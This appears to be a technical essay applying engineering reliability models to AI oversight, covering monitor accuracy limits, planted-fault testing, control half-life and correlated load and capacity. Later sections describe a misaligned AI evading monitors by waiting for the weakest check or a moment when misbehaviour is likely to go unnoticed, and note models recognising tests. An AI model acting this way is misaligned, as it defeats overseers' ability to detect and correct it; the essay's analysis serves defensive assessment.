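Many organisations now use AI models to watch other AI systems. In *The Oversight Gap*, the nine monitors read a record of an assistant giving a customer some personal information, and had to decide whether it belonged to someone else. The best score that any monitor can reach depends on the evidence:

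$$A \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}D$$

A is the balanced accuracy, which averages the share of leaks the monitor catches and the share of harmless records it passes. D is the total variation distance between leaks and harmless records, which runs from 0, if the two look exactly alike, to 1, if no leak ever looks exactly like a harmless record. When D is 0, even the most capable monitor can do no better than chance.

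When D was 1, the leaked value was plainly the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program scored 100%, while the nine models averaged 60.9%, and their scores had no detected link to general capability. Telling seven of them to check whether the value was the right kind raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

In the study's harder cases, where a single record could not reveal the leak, the remaining errors disappeared only when models had both better evidence and a rule for using it. Six models given the customer's true information averaged 68.2% without instructions, but all scored 100% when told to compare it with the assistant's answer. Models asked to imagine the missing evidence stayed at 50.4%.

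Telling a monitor what to compare can create blind spots. Monitors told to compare only the requested item missed 98.6% of leaks elsewhere in the response. When told to react to any difference, they caught most of those leaks but also flagged 75.7% of harmless responses. The most capable models in the study included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind today's best. Current models may need less guidance, but the evidence available to them still limits how well they can perform.

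Results for Anthropic's classifier show how much a monitor's measured capacity depends on the test. In the study with paid testers, it missed 11% of the dangerous commands. According to the newsletter Resilient Cyber, it missed 17% of real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, and it raised false alarms on 0.4% of ordinary traffic. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that it missed 81% in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. Changes to the classifier between tests may explain some of the difference, but a monitor's miss rate should also rise with the difficulty of the cases, as the probability of failure rises with load on any fragility curve.

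An assessor therefore cannot infer oversight capacity from a capability score, whether the monitor's or anyone else's. A more capable model may make a better monitor, but how much better depends on the evidence it sees, its instructions and the faults it has to detect.

### How capacity may decline

Measurements of oversight capacity can also go out of date. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and identified more than twenty ways current oversight methods could become less effective. AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, concludes that these methods largely work well on today's systems but rely on properties that future systems may not have.

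Many models reason in text that people and monitors can read, but developers could replace this with reasoning inside the model's internal state. Experts disagree about whether they will. Models are also getting better at recognising tests and changing their behaviour in response, which makes test results a poor guide to how they behave in use. Methods that examine a model's internal workings might compensate for these losses, but they are not yet mature. Many developers do not track the properties that oversight depends on, so they may not notice some of the decline.

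According to Taylor's summary, the report uses "likely" to mean a 55–75% chance that a problem will arise before AI fully automates AI research. Suppose that a monitor misses 5% of dangerous actions while it can read a model's reasoning and would miss 50% if it could not. If the loss of readable reasoning were "likely", the expected future miss rate would be between 30% and 39%. But the actual rate would be either 5% or 50%, so a single bell curve around the average would misrepresent what the assessor knows. It would be clearer to report both cases and the sign that would show which one applies. Taylor and colleagues similarly recommend that developers state which properties their safety arguments rely on and forecast whether those properties will last.

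People's capacity to oversee AI can also decline. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that long use of AI weakens the judgement overseers need, and they recommend rotating staff and deliberately preserving their skills. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* compares preserving these skills to requiring pilots to fly regularly without autopilot.

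### Fitting a curve to planted faults

An organisation can measure its oversight capacity by planting faults in ordinary work. It first collects faults and has specialists outside the review team grade their difficulty. It then mixes them into the work without telling the reviewers which items contain them, and records which faults they catch. It also has to record false alarms on sound work.

The next table gives invented results for a team that reviewed 200 planted faults. Difficulty is the time a specialist needs to find each fault.

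| Difficulty | Faults planted | Faults missed | Miss rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| 20 minutes | 40 | 7 | 17% |
| 40 minutes | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| 80 minutes | 40 | 27 | 67% |
| 160 minutes | 40 | 35 | 87% |

If capacity is lognormal, the miss rate p at difficulty x satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(p) = \frac{\ln x - \ln M}{\beta_R}$$

so plotting Φ⁻¹(p) against ln x gives a straight line. The line crosses zero at the median capacity, M, and its slope is 1/β_R. For these results, the best fit has a median of 51 minutes and a β_R (random variation) of 1.0. The standard error of ln M, about 0.10, is the part of β_U (knowledge uncertainty) that comes from sampling. It puts the median between 42 and 63 minutes with 95% confidence. Planting four times as many faults would halve the 0.10 but leave β_R near 1.0.

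The true β_U is probably larger. If the ten reviewers in the test came from a larger department, and the logarithms of individual reviewers' medians have a standard deviation of 0.5, sampling only ten reviewers adds an uncertainty of 0.5/√10, or about 0.16, to the estimate for the department's typical reviewer. Testing the same ten people on more faults would not reduce this uncertainty. Faults with the same grade may also differ as much as those in Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks did, so testing forty different faults is more informative than testing one fault forty times. Reviewers who suspect they are being tested may also be more alert than usual.

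These additions matter most at the safe end of the curve. The team's HCLPF is the difficulty at which the assessor has 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%. With sampling error alone, it is about 8 minutes. Adding a β_U of 0.3 for the difference between test and work lowers it to about 6 minutes. Both figures are below the difficulty of the easiest fault in the test, so they depend on the assumed shape of the curve's tail.

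Lapses of attention could make that shape wrong. If reviewers approve a fraction λ of items without looking, the miss rate is

$$p(x) = \lambda + (1 - \lambda)\,\Phi\left(\frac{\ln(x/M)}{\beta_R}\right)$$

If λ is 5% or more, the miss rate never falls below 5%, even for the easiest faults, so the HCLPF doesn't exist. Including some very easy faults in the test would show whether this is the case.

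Planted faults mainly test skill and attention, so the other components need separate tests. A drill can show how long people take to stop an agent, whether the person on duty has the authority to stop it, and whether the agent's changes can be undone. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes testing understanding by having independent auditors select a piece of AI research and question the people responsible for it, who must explain it without AI help. If they can't, development that depends on the work would stop until they can.

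### How many trials a low miss rate requires

Suppose reviewers catch every planted fault in n independent trials. Their true miss rate, p, may still be above zero, because a team with a small miss rate will often get through a short test without an error. The probability of no misses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

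If a monitor misses nothing in n trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its miss rate at about 3/n. The 3 approximates −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. A hundred trials without a miss therefore show only that the miss rate is below about 3%. In *The Oversight Gap*, monitors with the right evidence and rule made no errors in 80 trials of each kind, so the rule gives an upper bound of 3.75% on each error rate. The study's own bound is 4.5% because it uses a two-sided interval, which is slightly more cautious.

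To show that a team misses fewer than one fault in 10,000, an organisation would need about 30,000 trials without a miss. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours of review, or almost three years of one person's work. A single miss would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials. AI monitors can complete this many trials quickly, but the trials also have to be independent and resemble the real load. Thirty thousand variations on a few known faults provide little evidence about a fault that nobody has thought of, and a new AI model may make the results obsolete.

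### Asking experts about the rest

Some inputs cannot be tested, such as how well a team would catch faults hidden by a system more capable than any that exists. For these the assessor has to rely on expert judgement, and the NRC has a procedure for collecting it, NUREG-2255. *Use of Expert Elicitation Guidance to Inform a Small-Scale Knowledge Judgment Application* (Coles, Baweja and Jefferson, 2024) summarises the procedure and describes a small trial.

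Expert elicitation aims to represent the range of views among specialists, including how widely they differ. The organisers first define the question and choose a panel that covers the field. Panel members speak for themselves, not their employers, and disclose conflicts of interest. They all receive the same data, help refine the question, learn about common biases and practise estimating probabilities. In a workshop, they form initial judgements, challenge one another's reasoning and revise their views. The organisers then combine the judgements and document the data, the reasoning and the remaining disagreement. Outside reviewers should observe the whole process.

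Coles and colleagues used the procedure to study how analysts should estimate the time required and the time available in a nuclear emergency. Six experts met online for two and a half hours, and two more replied by email. They discussed methods and pitfalls but estimated no numbers, and the budget did not cover outside reviewers. The trial shows that a small team can follow most of the procedure, but it did not test whether the procedure would produce accurate probabilities.

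The organisers could ask each expert for a range that has a 90% chance of containing a review team's median capacity against a specified future AI system. If one expert answers 20 to 80 minutes and another 5 to 20, Ellingwood's method gives medians of 40 and 10 minutes, each with a spread of 0.42. Weighting the experts equally gives a combined median of 20 minutes and a spread of 0.81, with almost three-quarters of the variance coming from their disagreement. Before accepting the wider spread, the organisers should find out whether the experts have different systems in mind.

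Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid than in nuclear engineering, because many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it. Experts on future AI also have no long operating record to check their estimates against. The organisers can at least ask them to predict the results of the next planted-fault test, then give less weight to experts whose ranges prove too narrow.

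| Input | Unit | How to estimate it | Best published evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Share of AI activity that overseers can see, and how well it separates harmful from harmless | Audit the logs, and compare records of known good and bad behaviour | Coverage of about 99.9% at OpenAI (miclchen); accuracy limits in *The Oversight Gap* | Whether models' reasoning will stay readable |
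| Time | Minutes from first signal to completed response | Timed drills | Review within 30 minutes of a session's end at OpenAI (miclchen) | Distribution of response times in AI incidents |
| Skill | Difficulty of the hardest fault caught | Planted faults, with a fitted median, β_R and β_U | 39% of silent defects fixed (Dissanayake and colleagues); 13.6% of dangerous commands caught (Hyrax) | Tests with graded difficulty in ordinary work |
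| Authority | Share of drills in which the person on duty could order a stop | Unannounced drills, and written assignments of roles | Incomplete public record of who can withdraw a model (Help Net Security) | Whether people use their authority when stopping is costly |
| Correction | Share of harmful changes undone in time | Shutdown and recovery drills | Individual accidents such as Knight Capital (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*) | Success rates for stopping and reversing AI agents |

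## Repeated demands and evidence from survival

Planted faults and drills show how likely overseers are to fail on one occasion. An organisation that runs AI systems all year also needs to know the chance of at least one failure in that year. Vrouwenvelder calls practically all statements about reliability meaningless without a stated period. In the standard example, load exceeds capacity on 0.27% of occasions. With one occasion a day, the chance of at least one failure in a year is about 62% if the days are independent, but it can be below 4% if they are not.

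### The control half-life

Engels and colleagues propose a measure for the simplest case. Suppose that people depend on oversight at regular intervals of length τ, that they lose control on each occasion with probability p, and that they can never regain it. The chance that they still have control after time t is

$$P(t) = (1 - p)^{t/\tau}$$

The "control half-life" is the time at which this chance reaches one half:

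$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1 - p)}\,\tau$$

If p is 10%, the half-life is 6.6 occasions, and the chance of keeping control through 50 occasions is 0.5%. Lowering p to 5% raises the half-life to 13.5 occasions. Doubling the time between occasions lengthens the half-life in calendar time by almost as much, so Engels and colleagues want the frequency of risky occasions measured as well as p. They suggest that wise policy and system design could greatly reduce that frequency.

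The formula assumes that a failure is permanent, which is a strong assumption for most of the failures an organisation can measure, such as missed errors. For failures that people recover from, the expected number per year is more useful than a half-life. The formula also assumes that p is known and that the occasions are independent, and these assumptions matter more over longer periods.

### Occasions that share a capacity

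Suppose p is a fixed number that nobody knows. An assessor represents the uncertainty with a Beta(1,9) distribution, whose density, 9(1 − p)⁸, is highest near zero and which averages 10%. For any given p, the chance of surviving n occasions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over the possible values of p gives

$$\int_0^1 9(1-p)^8\,(1-p)^n\,dp = \frac{9}{9+n}$$

For 50 occasions this is 15%, about thirty times the 0.5% from the half-life formula, although both calculations give a 10% chance of failure on the first occasion. Most of the long-run survival comes from cases where p was small all along. The half-life is also no longer constant, since the chance of survival falls to a half after 9 occasions, to a quarter after another 18, and to an eighth after another 36.

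Sharing p across occasions does not lower the expected number of failures. If people recover from each one, 50 occasions bring an average of five failures whether or not p is shared. Sharing concentrates the failures in the cases where oversight was weak from the start. If a hundred companies all use the same monitoring tool, their regulator should therefore expect either few of them to have trouble or many at once.

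The gap is widest when capacity never varies. If one capacity and n loads are drawn from the same continuous distribution, the overseers survive every load only if the capacity is the largest of the n + 1 numbers. Each number is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance of survival is 1/(n + 1). Load exceeds capacity half the time, so treating the occasions as independent would wrongly give (1/2)ⁿ. For ten loads, the chance is 9.1%, but assuming independence gives 0.1%.

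To handle a fixed capacity in the interference calculation, the assessor finds the chance of surviving all n loads at each possible capacity, and only then averages:

$$P(\text{survive } n) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} f_C(x)\,\big[F_L(x)\big]^n\,dx$$

The table applies this to the standard example, where capacity has a standard deviation of 10. In the middle column, all of that standard deviation comes from random variation, so capacity changes on every occasion. In the right-hand column, capacity stays the same, and the standard deviation comes entirely from not knowing its value.

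| Occasions | Chance of at least one failure, capacity redrawn each time | Chance of at least one failure, one fixed capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 23% | 2.5% |
| 365 | 62% | 3.6% |

The two columns agree for a single occasion but differ by a factor of about 17 over a year. An assessor who knows only the overall spread of capacity cannot tell where the risk lies between the two yearly figures.

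Vrouwenvelder treats a structure's resistance in the same order, since resistance carries over from one storm to the next and the wind does not. Earthquake engineers often simplify the calculation by averaging over the building's uncertain properties first. Beck et al. (2022) report in *On the ergodicity assumption in Performance-Based Engineering* that the resulting error is negligible when the annual rate of collapse is small but could be significant over a building's lifetime. The full calculation takes more computing because each simulated building should be tested against the whole set of earthquakes (Beck, 2024, *The Ergodicity Assumption in Performance-Based Engineering*).

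There is evidence that an AI agent's repeated attempts at a task tend to succeed or fail together. METR has agents attempt the same task several times. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of these sets, compared with about 60% expected if attempts were independent.

An assessor could look for the same pattern in oversight by giving each planted fault to two reviewers. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of the faults. If they succeed or fail independently, both will catch a given fault 36% of the time. If both find the same faults obvious and miss the rest, they catch the same 60%, and the second reviewer finds nothing the first missed.

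Shared quantities can also make a failure rate appear to fall. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a person. This is the half-life formula with minutes of work in place of occasions. It implies that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Ord noted that a mixture of easier and harder tasks would make the failure rate appear to decline, even if it was constant within every task.

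In 2026 Ord abandoned the hypothesis, concluding that agents' failure rates really do decline as a task goes on. Zhao proves that METR's curves of success against task length cannot establish this. If success falls gradually enough with length, a mixture of constant failure rates produces exactly the same curve. Similarly, the failure rate in a group of oversight teams may drop from year to year because the weak teams have already failed and left, even if none of the others has improved.

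### How much a clean record proves

Each survival is also evidence about p. By Bayes' rule, n occasions without a failure multiply the density at each possible p by (1 − p)ⁿ. In the Beta example the density becomes proportional to (1 − p)⁸⁺ⁿ, and the expected failure probability on the next occasion is

$$\mathrm{E}[p \mid n \text{ survivals}] = \frac{1}{10 + n}$$

It falls from 10% to 5% after ten survivals and to 1.7% after fifty. Multiplying the improving chances of survival gives the earlier result:

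$$\frac{9}{10}\times\frac{10}{11}\times\cdots\times\frac{8+n}{9+n} = \frac{9}{9+n}$$

Someone who multiplies by 90% every time is ignoring what the overseers would have learned along the way.

The learning is slow, though. Reaching an expected failure probability of one in a thousand would take 990 survivals. After 50 survivals, the chance of surviving another 50 is only 54%, and the chance of survival stays at 90% or more for only the next six occasions. Those six occasions would take six weeks at one a week, but less than a week if the organisation expanded to ten a week.

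Aircraft regulators handle a similar problem in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) supposes that flight tests provide about 1,000 flights, while all the aircraft of one type may eventually make between 100 million and a billion. The tests could never support confidence in that many flights. But at certification the regulator needs confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet. If those months go well, they support confidence in the next six months of a larger fleet. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021) formalizes this practice mathematically for self-driving cars.

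Developers of aircraft software can have some confidence that it contains no relevant faults. However many flights follow, the chance of survival is at least as high as the chance that the software has no such faults. Oversight has no similar minimum, because nobody could reasonably believe that a team of reviewers will never miss anything.

The result also depends on the assessor's initial beliefs. Strigini (2025) gives the example of 90% confidence that the chance of a mishap is one in ten million per mission, with a 10% chance that it is one in a hundred. The average is about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the 10% doubt. After 500 missions without a mishap, the average would fall to about seven in a million, since a system with a 1% failure rate would almost certainly have failed by then. But running those 500 missions carries a 10% chance of a mishap. That risk may be acceptable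 when people can repair the system's failures, but it is much harder to accept when the failure is a permanent loss of oversight.

An occasion with no reported failure counts as a survival only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If only one failure in ten would be noticed, fifty such occasions in the Beta example lower the expected failure probability to about 7%, compared with 1.7% if every failure were visible. This is a serious problem for AI oversight, given how confident participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were about code that still had defects.

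A year without incident may also mean that the overseers faced no load. It is as consistent with an AI system that never misbehaved as with a strong team. If a new model misbehaves more often or hides its faults better, the organisation can rely only on what the record showed about the team, and it may not know how much that was.

### Proof loading

Ordinary loads are mostly light, so they can take a long time to reveal a weakness. Bridge engineers can instead run a proof load test, using heavy vehicles or ballast on a loading frame to increase the load in steps to a target well above normal traffic. If the bridge holds, they can rule out any capacity below that target.

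de Vries, Lantsoght and colleagues (2023), in *Time-dependent reliability assessment of existing concrete bridges with varying knowledge levels*, distinguish this from a diagnostic test, which uses moderate loads to measure how a bridge responds, and from a collapse test. In October 2016, for example, engineers pressed on the Vechtbrug in the Netherlands with a hydraulic jack until it failed. Every truck that crosses a bridge is, in a sense, a small proof test too.

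If F is the cumulative distribution of a fixed capacity, and the overseers have survived a load of x₀, their chance of failing at a heavier load x is

$$P(C < x \mid C > x_0) = \frac{F(x) - F(x_0)}{1 - F(x_0)}$$

Suppose an assessor believes that oversight capacity is normally distributed with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and the overseers then survive a load of 45.

| Next load | Chance of failure before the test | Chance of failure after surviving 45 |
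|---|---|---|
| 40 | 16% | 0 |
| 50 | 50% | 28% |
| 60 | 84% | 77% |
| 70 | 98% | 97% |

The test nearly halves the risk at 50 but barely changes it at 60 or 70. Repeating it would not reduce the risk further, because when capacity is fixed, only the heaviest load handled so far matters. A thousand successes at 45 are no more informative than one. A company that has overseen many weak AI systems without trouble has therefore learned little about whether it could oversee a much stronger one.

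Reviewers vary from day to day, so a single success rules out less than it would if capacity were fixed. If capacity also varies randomly around its unknown mean with a standard deviation of 10, the chance of failing at a load of 45 is 36% before the test and 24% after one success. More successes at the same load would then be informative, because they would show that the mean is probably well above 45.

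The equivalent test for oversight is to plant faults that are harder to find than any the reviewers normally see. Failing this test is safer than failing a bridge test, because a planted fault that reviewers miss can be removed. The example above had a 31% chance of failing the test itself, which for a bridge could mean collapse. However, an assessor can't easily make faults as subtle as a future AI system's, whereas a bridge engineer can always add more ballast.

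Vrouwenvelder calls the proof load "the ultimate test" but advises engineers to consider carefully what remains uncertain afterwards. One uncertainty is whether the tested part represents the rest. De Vries (2026), in *Structural reliability updating through proof load testing*, calculates how much heavier the load must be when engineers test only some of a bridge's spans, which depends on how closely the spans' strengths are related. Similarly, testing only the day shift leaves it uncertain whether the result applies to the night shift.

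De Vries also shows that engineers can learn from how a bridge behaves under load, not only from whether it holds. Combining measurements from the test with laboratory data allowed test loads up to 25% lower in some cases. An assessor who plants faults could similarly record how long reviewers took to find them and how sure they were, since a fault caught in the last minute suggests a smaller margin than one caught immediately.

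Even a modest change in conditions can make a record much weaker evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car with a clean winter record that now has to drive in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. They find that, under the most pessimistic prior consistent with the assessor's beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure are worth only about 120 summer ones. More winter driving soon stops helping, because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about summer.

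These figures come from an invented example in which the car stays the same. An organisation that replaces an AI model with a more capable one is in a weaker position, because it has changed the system and has reason to expect a heavier load.

### When load grows and capacity declines

Survival is reassuring because it shows that capacity was sufficient for past loads. If loads grow or capacity falls, that reassurance wears off. Engineers' methods for calculating risk under these conditions are called time-dependent reliability. The basic quantity is the chance of failing in year i, given survival until then:

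$$h_i = \frac{Q_i - Q_{i-1}}{1 - Q_{i-1}}$$

where Q_i is the probability of having failed by the end of year i.

In this example, the unknown capacity again has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the heaviest load in the first year is exactly 45. A load that rises by 3 a year while capacity falls by 2 has the same effect as a load that rises by 5 while capacity stays constant, because both reduce the margin by 5 a year.

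| Year | Failure given survival so far, constant margin | Margin shrinks by 1 a year | Margin shrinks by 5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 0 | 5.2% | 28% |
| 3 | 0 | 5.7% | 38% |
| 4 | 0 | 6.3% | 49% |

If the margin stays constant, surviving one year shows that the overseers will survive later years too. If it shrinks slowly, surviving the first year still removes most of the risk, but the remaining risk gradually rises. If it shrinks quickly, the overseers are in more danger in the third year than in the first, despite two years of success.

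De Vries works through a realistic version for an imaginary 10-metre concrete bridge built in 1960. If traffic and the concrete's strength stayed constant, the bridge's estimated reliability would rise every year, because each year without a collapse is evidence of strength. In the full model, traffic loads grow by about 0.4% of their 2015 level each year, and after the first two decades the bridge loses about 0.25% of its strength each year. By around 2020, its reliability no longer meets the required index of 4, which corresponds to a yearly failure probability of about one in 32,000.

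A proof test in 2020, at roughly one and a half times the heaviest traffic load of a typical year, keeps the estimated reliability above the requirement for ten years. A heavier test in 2030 extends this to 2040. The engineers could apply the heavier load in 2020 and cover both decades at once, but they would be more likely to break the bridge. During each test, the bridge's reliability is far below the requirement, so the engineers have to close the area underneath.

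An AI assessor could plan tests in the same way, making each test hard enough to last until the next, but the intervals would have to be much shorter. If the difficulty of hidden faults grew as fast as METR's time horizon did on its slower trend, a test meant to last a year would need faults 3.3 times as hard as today's. Slower progress in AI would give overseers more time, but they could still fall behind. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a mathematical study of runaway AI progress, includes a case in which diverting labour from AI research to oversight prevents the runaway, but oversight still fails to keep pace.

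Repeated loads can also wear a part out. *System fatigue reliability modelling under stochastic cyclic load* (Xie, Wang and Lin, 2008) extended the interference model to fatigue, where a part's life depends on the stress in each load cycle. The closest parallel in oversight is a reviewer worn down by approving fifty requests in a row.

When the failure probability changes over time, a single figure per occasion no longer describes the risk. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) recommends instead reporting the probability of operating without failure over a future period. For three teams of overseers with the same record of surviving the first year in the table, the chance of getting through the next three years is 100% if the margin stays constant, 84% if it shrinks by 1 a year, and 23% if it shrinks by 5 a year.

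## When load and capacity influence each other

AI systems, their users and their overseers respond to one another, so load and capacity can affect each other. A new model may make work harder to check and also help people check it. A user may look for a reviewer who approves everything, and a company may cut its review team after a reassuring risk report. De Vries's bridge is different because, although it weakens while its traffic gets heavier, its weakening does not make the trucks heavier. Similarly, the strength of an earthquake does not depend on the building it shakes.

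The strongest objection to using the engineers' model for AI oversight combines three problems. Load and capacity may be correlated, someone may choose the load with the capacity in mind, and each may change the other over time.

### Correlation

If load and capacity are correlated, the mean margin stays the same but its variance becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(C - L) = \sigma_C^2 + \sigma_L^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_C\,\sigma_L$$

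where ρ is the correlation, from −1 to 1. If the two quantities are jointly normal, the rest of the calculation is unchanged. In the standard example, the variance is 116 − 80ρ.

| Correlation | Variance of the margin | Reliability index | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 52 | 4.16 | 0.002% |
| +0.4 | 84 | 3.27 | 0.05% |
| 0 | 116 | 2.79 | 0.27% |
| −0.4 | 148 | 2.47 | 0.68% |
| −0.8 | 180 | 2.24 | 1.3% |

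Failure is about 800 times as likely in the last row as in the first, although the means and spreads are the same. A positive correlation lowers the risk because capacity tends to be high when load is high.

The correlation between load and capacity could plausibly be positive or negative. Capacity rises with load if a company uses its newest model to monitor work as well as do it, so that better help arrives with harder work. It falls if a heavy load tires reviewers, or if the AI's explanations become more persuasive as its work gets harder to check. In the standard example, each extra unit of load changes capacity by an average of 2.5ρ units, where ρ is the correlation. At a correlation of +0.4, the added capacity exactly offsets the added load on average. A correlation of +0.8 requires two units of added capacity for every unit of added load, which seems optimistic.

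The sign of the correlation between load and capacity may also depend on the timescale. Over several generations of models, the difficulty of the work and the quality of the monitors may rise together, while within a single day a rush of work exhausts the reviewers. An assessor who pooled several years of records could find a positive correlation and miss the negative one that matters on days when work surges. The calculation also requires the correlation on occasions when the AI misbehaves, and a monitor that is a copy of the worker may stop helping then.

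Estimating ρ, the correlation between load and capacity, takes a lot of data. Suppose an assessor measured both on 50 occasions and found no correlation. The true value could still plausibly lie anywhere from −0.28 to +0.28, which puts the failure probability between 0.10% and 0.54%.

For other distributions, the interference integral needs one change. The assessor replaces F_C(x), the overall chance that capacity is below x, with the chance that it is below x when the load is x:

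$$P_f = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} f_L(x)\,P(C < x \mid L = x)\,dx$$

For particular families of distributions, statisticians have derived the probability that stress exceeds strength when the two are dependent. *Marshall-Olkin exponential shock model covering all range of dependence* (2020) gives one such derivation.

### Bounds for unknown dependence

An assessor may know how load and capacity each vary but not how they vary together. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov asked how far the distribution of a sum can range when only the distributions of its two terms are known. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024) credits the first solutions to Makarov and Rüschendorf, who found them independently in 1982. It also gives the best possible bounds for a difference, such as the margin between capacity and load. *Explicit Bounds for the Distribution Function of the Sum*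 (2011) states the theorem for sums.

The upper bound has a short proof. Choose any level x. If the load is at most x and the capacity is at least x, oversight does not fail. A failure therefore requires the load to be above x or the capacity to be below it, so

$$P_f \le P(L > x) + P(C < x)$$

This bound holds for every x and is tightest at the x that minimizes the right-hand side. In the standard example, that x is about 29.7, where the two bell curves cross. The load is above this level on 0.7% of occasions and the capacity is below it on 2.1%, so the failure probability is at most 2.9%, however load and capacity depend on each other. The lower bound is practically zero.

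The 2.9% is also the area where the two bell curves overlap. This area is therefore the correct worst-case failure probability if nobody knows how load and capacity are related, though many readers mistake it for the failure probability itself.

Even a perfect negative correlation between normal variables gives a failure probability of only 1.6%. The worst case is higher because the heaviest 2.9% of loads all fall on the 2.9% of occasions when the overseers are weakest, and each of those loads exceeds the capacity available. On the other 97% of occasions, capacity can rise with load, so the overall correlation could be as high as +0.7. An assessor who measured that correlation and used the normal formula would report a failure probability below 0.01%. Ordinary days mostly determine the overall correlation, so it can hide the dependence that causes the failures. It would be better to plant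 faults on the busiest days and measure how many the overseers miss.

*Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) surveys methods for using partial information about dependence. An assessor who knows only the means and standard deviations, and not the shapes of the distributions or the correlation, gets a weaker guarantee than in the example, because Cantelli's inequality allows a failure probability of up to 17.9%. But correlation doesn't require a different kind of model, whether or not its value is known.

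### Choosing the weak moment

The analysis so far has assumed that load arrives by chance. But an AI system that pursues a goal its overseers would reject, or a user who wants the system to do something forbidden, may be able to choose when to act. The relevant capacity is then the minimum, which may be far below the average.

Suppose an organisation has 50 independent checks, and each has a 1% chance of being too weak on a given day. Misbehaviour at a random check meets a weak one 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of the 50 is weak is

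$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{50} = 39\%$$

A system that could recognise the weak check would therefore have an opportunity to exploit it on 39% of days. Improving the average check would do little to reduce this figure if the weakest check did not improve. Halving every check's chance of being weak would reduce it to 22%.

In the standard example, a load that meets one random capacity exceeds it 0.27% of the time. If the same load can go to the weakest of 50 independent capacities, the calculation becomes

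$$P_f = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} f_L(x)\left\{1 - [1 - F_C(x)]^{50}\right\}dx$$

which is 11%. This assumes that whoever chooses can see all 50 capacities. Someone with no information about them would do no better than chance, so the value of choice depends on what the chooser can find out.

The chance of an opening also depends on how the checks are related. If they share a flaw and are all weak together on 1% of days, the chance falls from 39% to 1%. But if all 50 checks examine the same action and any one of them can stop it, independent checks would practically never all fail, whereas checks with a shared flaw would all fail on 1% of days. *Quantifying Dependence Effects on k-out-of-n Reliability Relative to the Independent Benchmark* (2026) notes that the effect of dependence varies with how the components are arranged and how many must work for the system to work. A company that uses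 the same monitor everywhere has fewer isolated weak spots, but a single flaw in that monitor weakens every check at once.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts have already debated whether probability models should be used for adversaries that can choose their actions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers had developed for nuclear reactors. This method multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that the attack succeeds, and the consequences of success. The product of the first two factors has the same form as P(M) × P(L > C | M), the probability that an AI system misbehaves and its overseers fail.

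Ezell and colleagues (2010) defended the method, arguing that estimating these probabilities is not fundamentally different from estimating those of natural hazards. Brown and Cox (2011) disagreed in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, because attackers can do research before they act, and some of it may concern the defender's estimates.

An estimate can become wrong because an attacker responds to it. In one example, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will have prepared for them, avoids the bottom two because they probably won't work, and chooses the third. The two attacks the experts considered most likely then have no chance of happening. In another example, an attacker with no information of his own copies the defender's ranking and attempts the attack ranked first, so a random ranking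 would have been just as accurate.

Overseers can also make an estimate wrong by acting on it. Suppose a company is willing to accept a failure probability of 1%, learns from a published estimate that its own is 0.27%, and reduces mean capacity from 50 to 45 to save money. Its failure probability is then 1.0%, not the published 0.27%.

Brown and Cox describe a subtler problem, in which an attacker waits until the chance of success reaches some threshold. The probability of success given an attack then depends on the threshold, which the formula does not include. As an invented example for AI, suppose the chance that misbehaviour would go unnoticed varies evenly between 0 and 20% from day to day. A system that misbehaves on random days escapes notice 10% of the time. One that waits for a chance of at least 18% acts only a tenth as often but escapes notice 19% of the time. Its log would show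 far fewer incidents, but if a single success could do irreversible damage, it might still be more dangerous.

The paper's main example does not require the attacker to know anything about the defender's analysis. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and the attacker can attempt only one. On a scale where an undefended success causes a loss of 100, the defender can reduce the loss to 10 for one plan or to 20 for both. An analyst who assumes that the attacker will choose B would defend only B. The table gives the expected loss for three levels of knowledge, using the paper's attack probabilities.

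| What the attacker can learn in advance | Defend B heavily | Defend both lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 6 | 12 |
| Whether B would succeed | 18 | 14.4 |
| Whether each plan would succeed | 34.2 | 14.4 |

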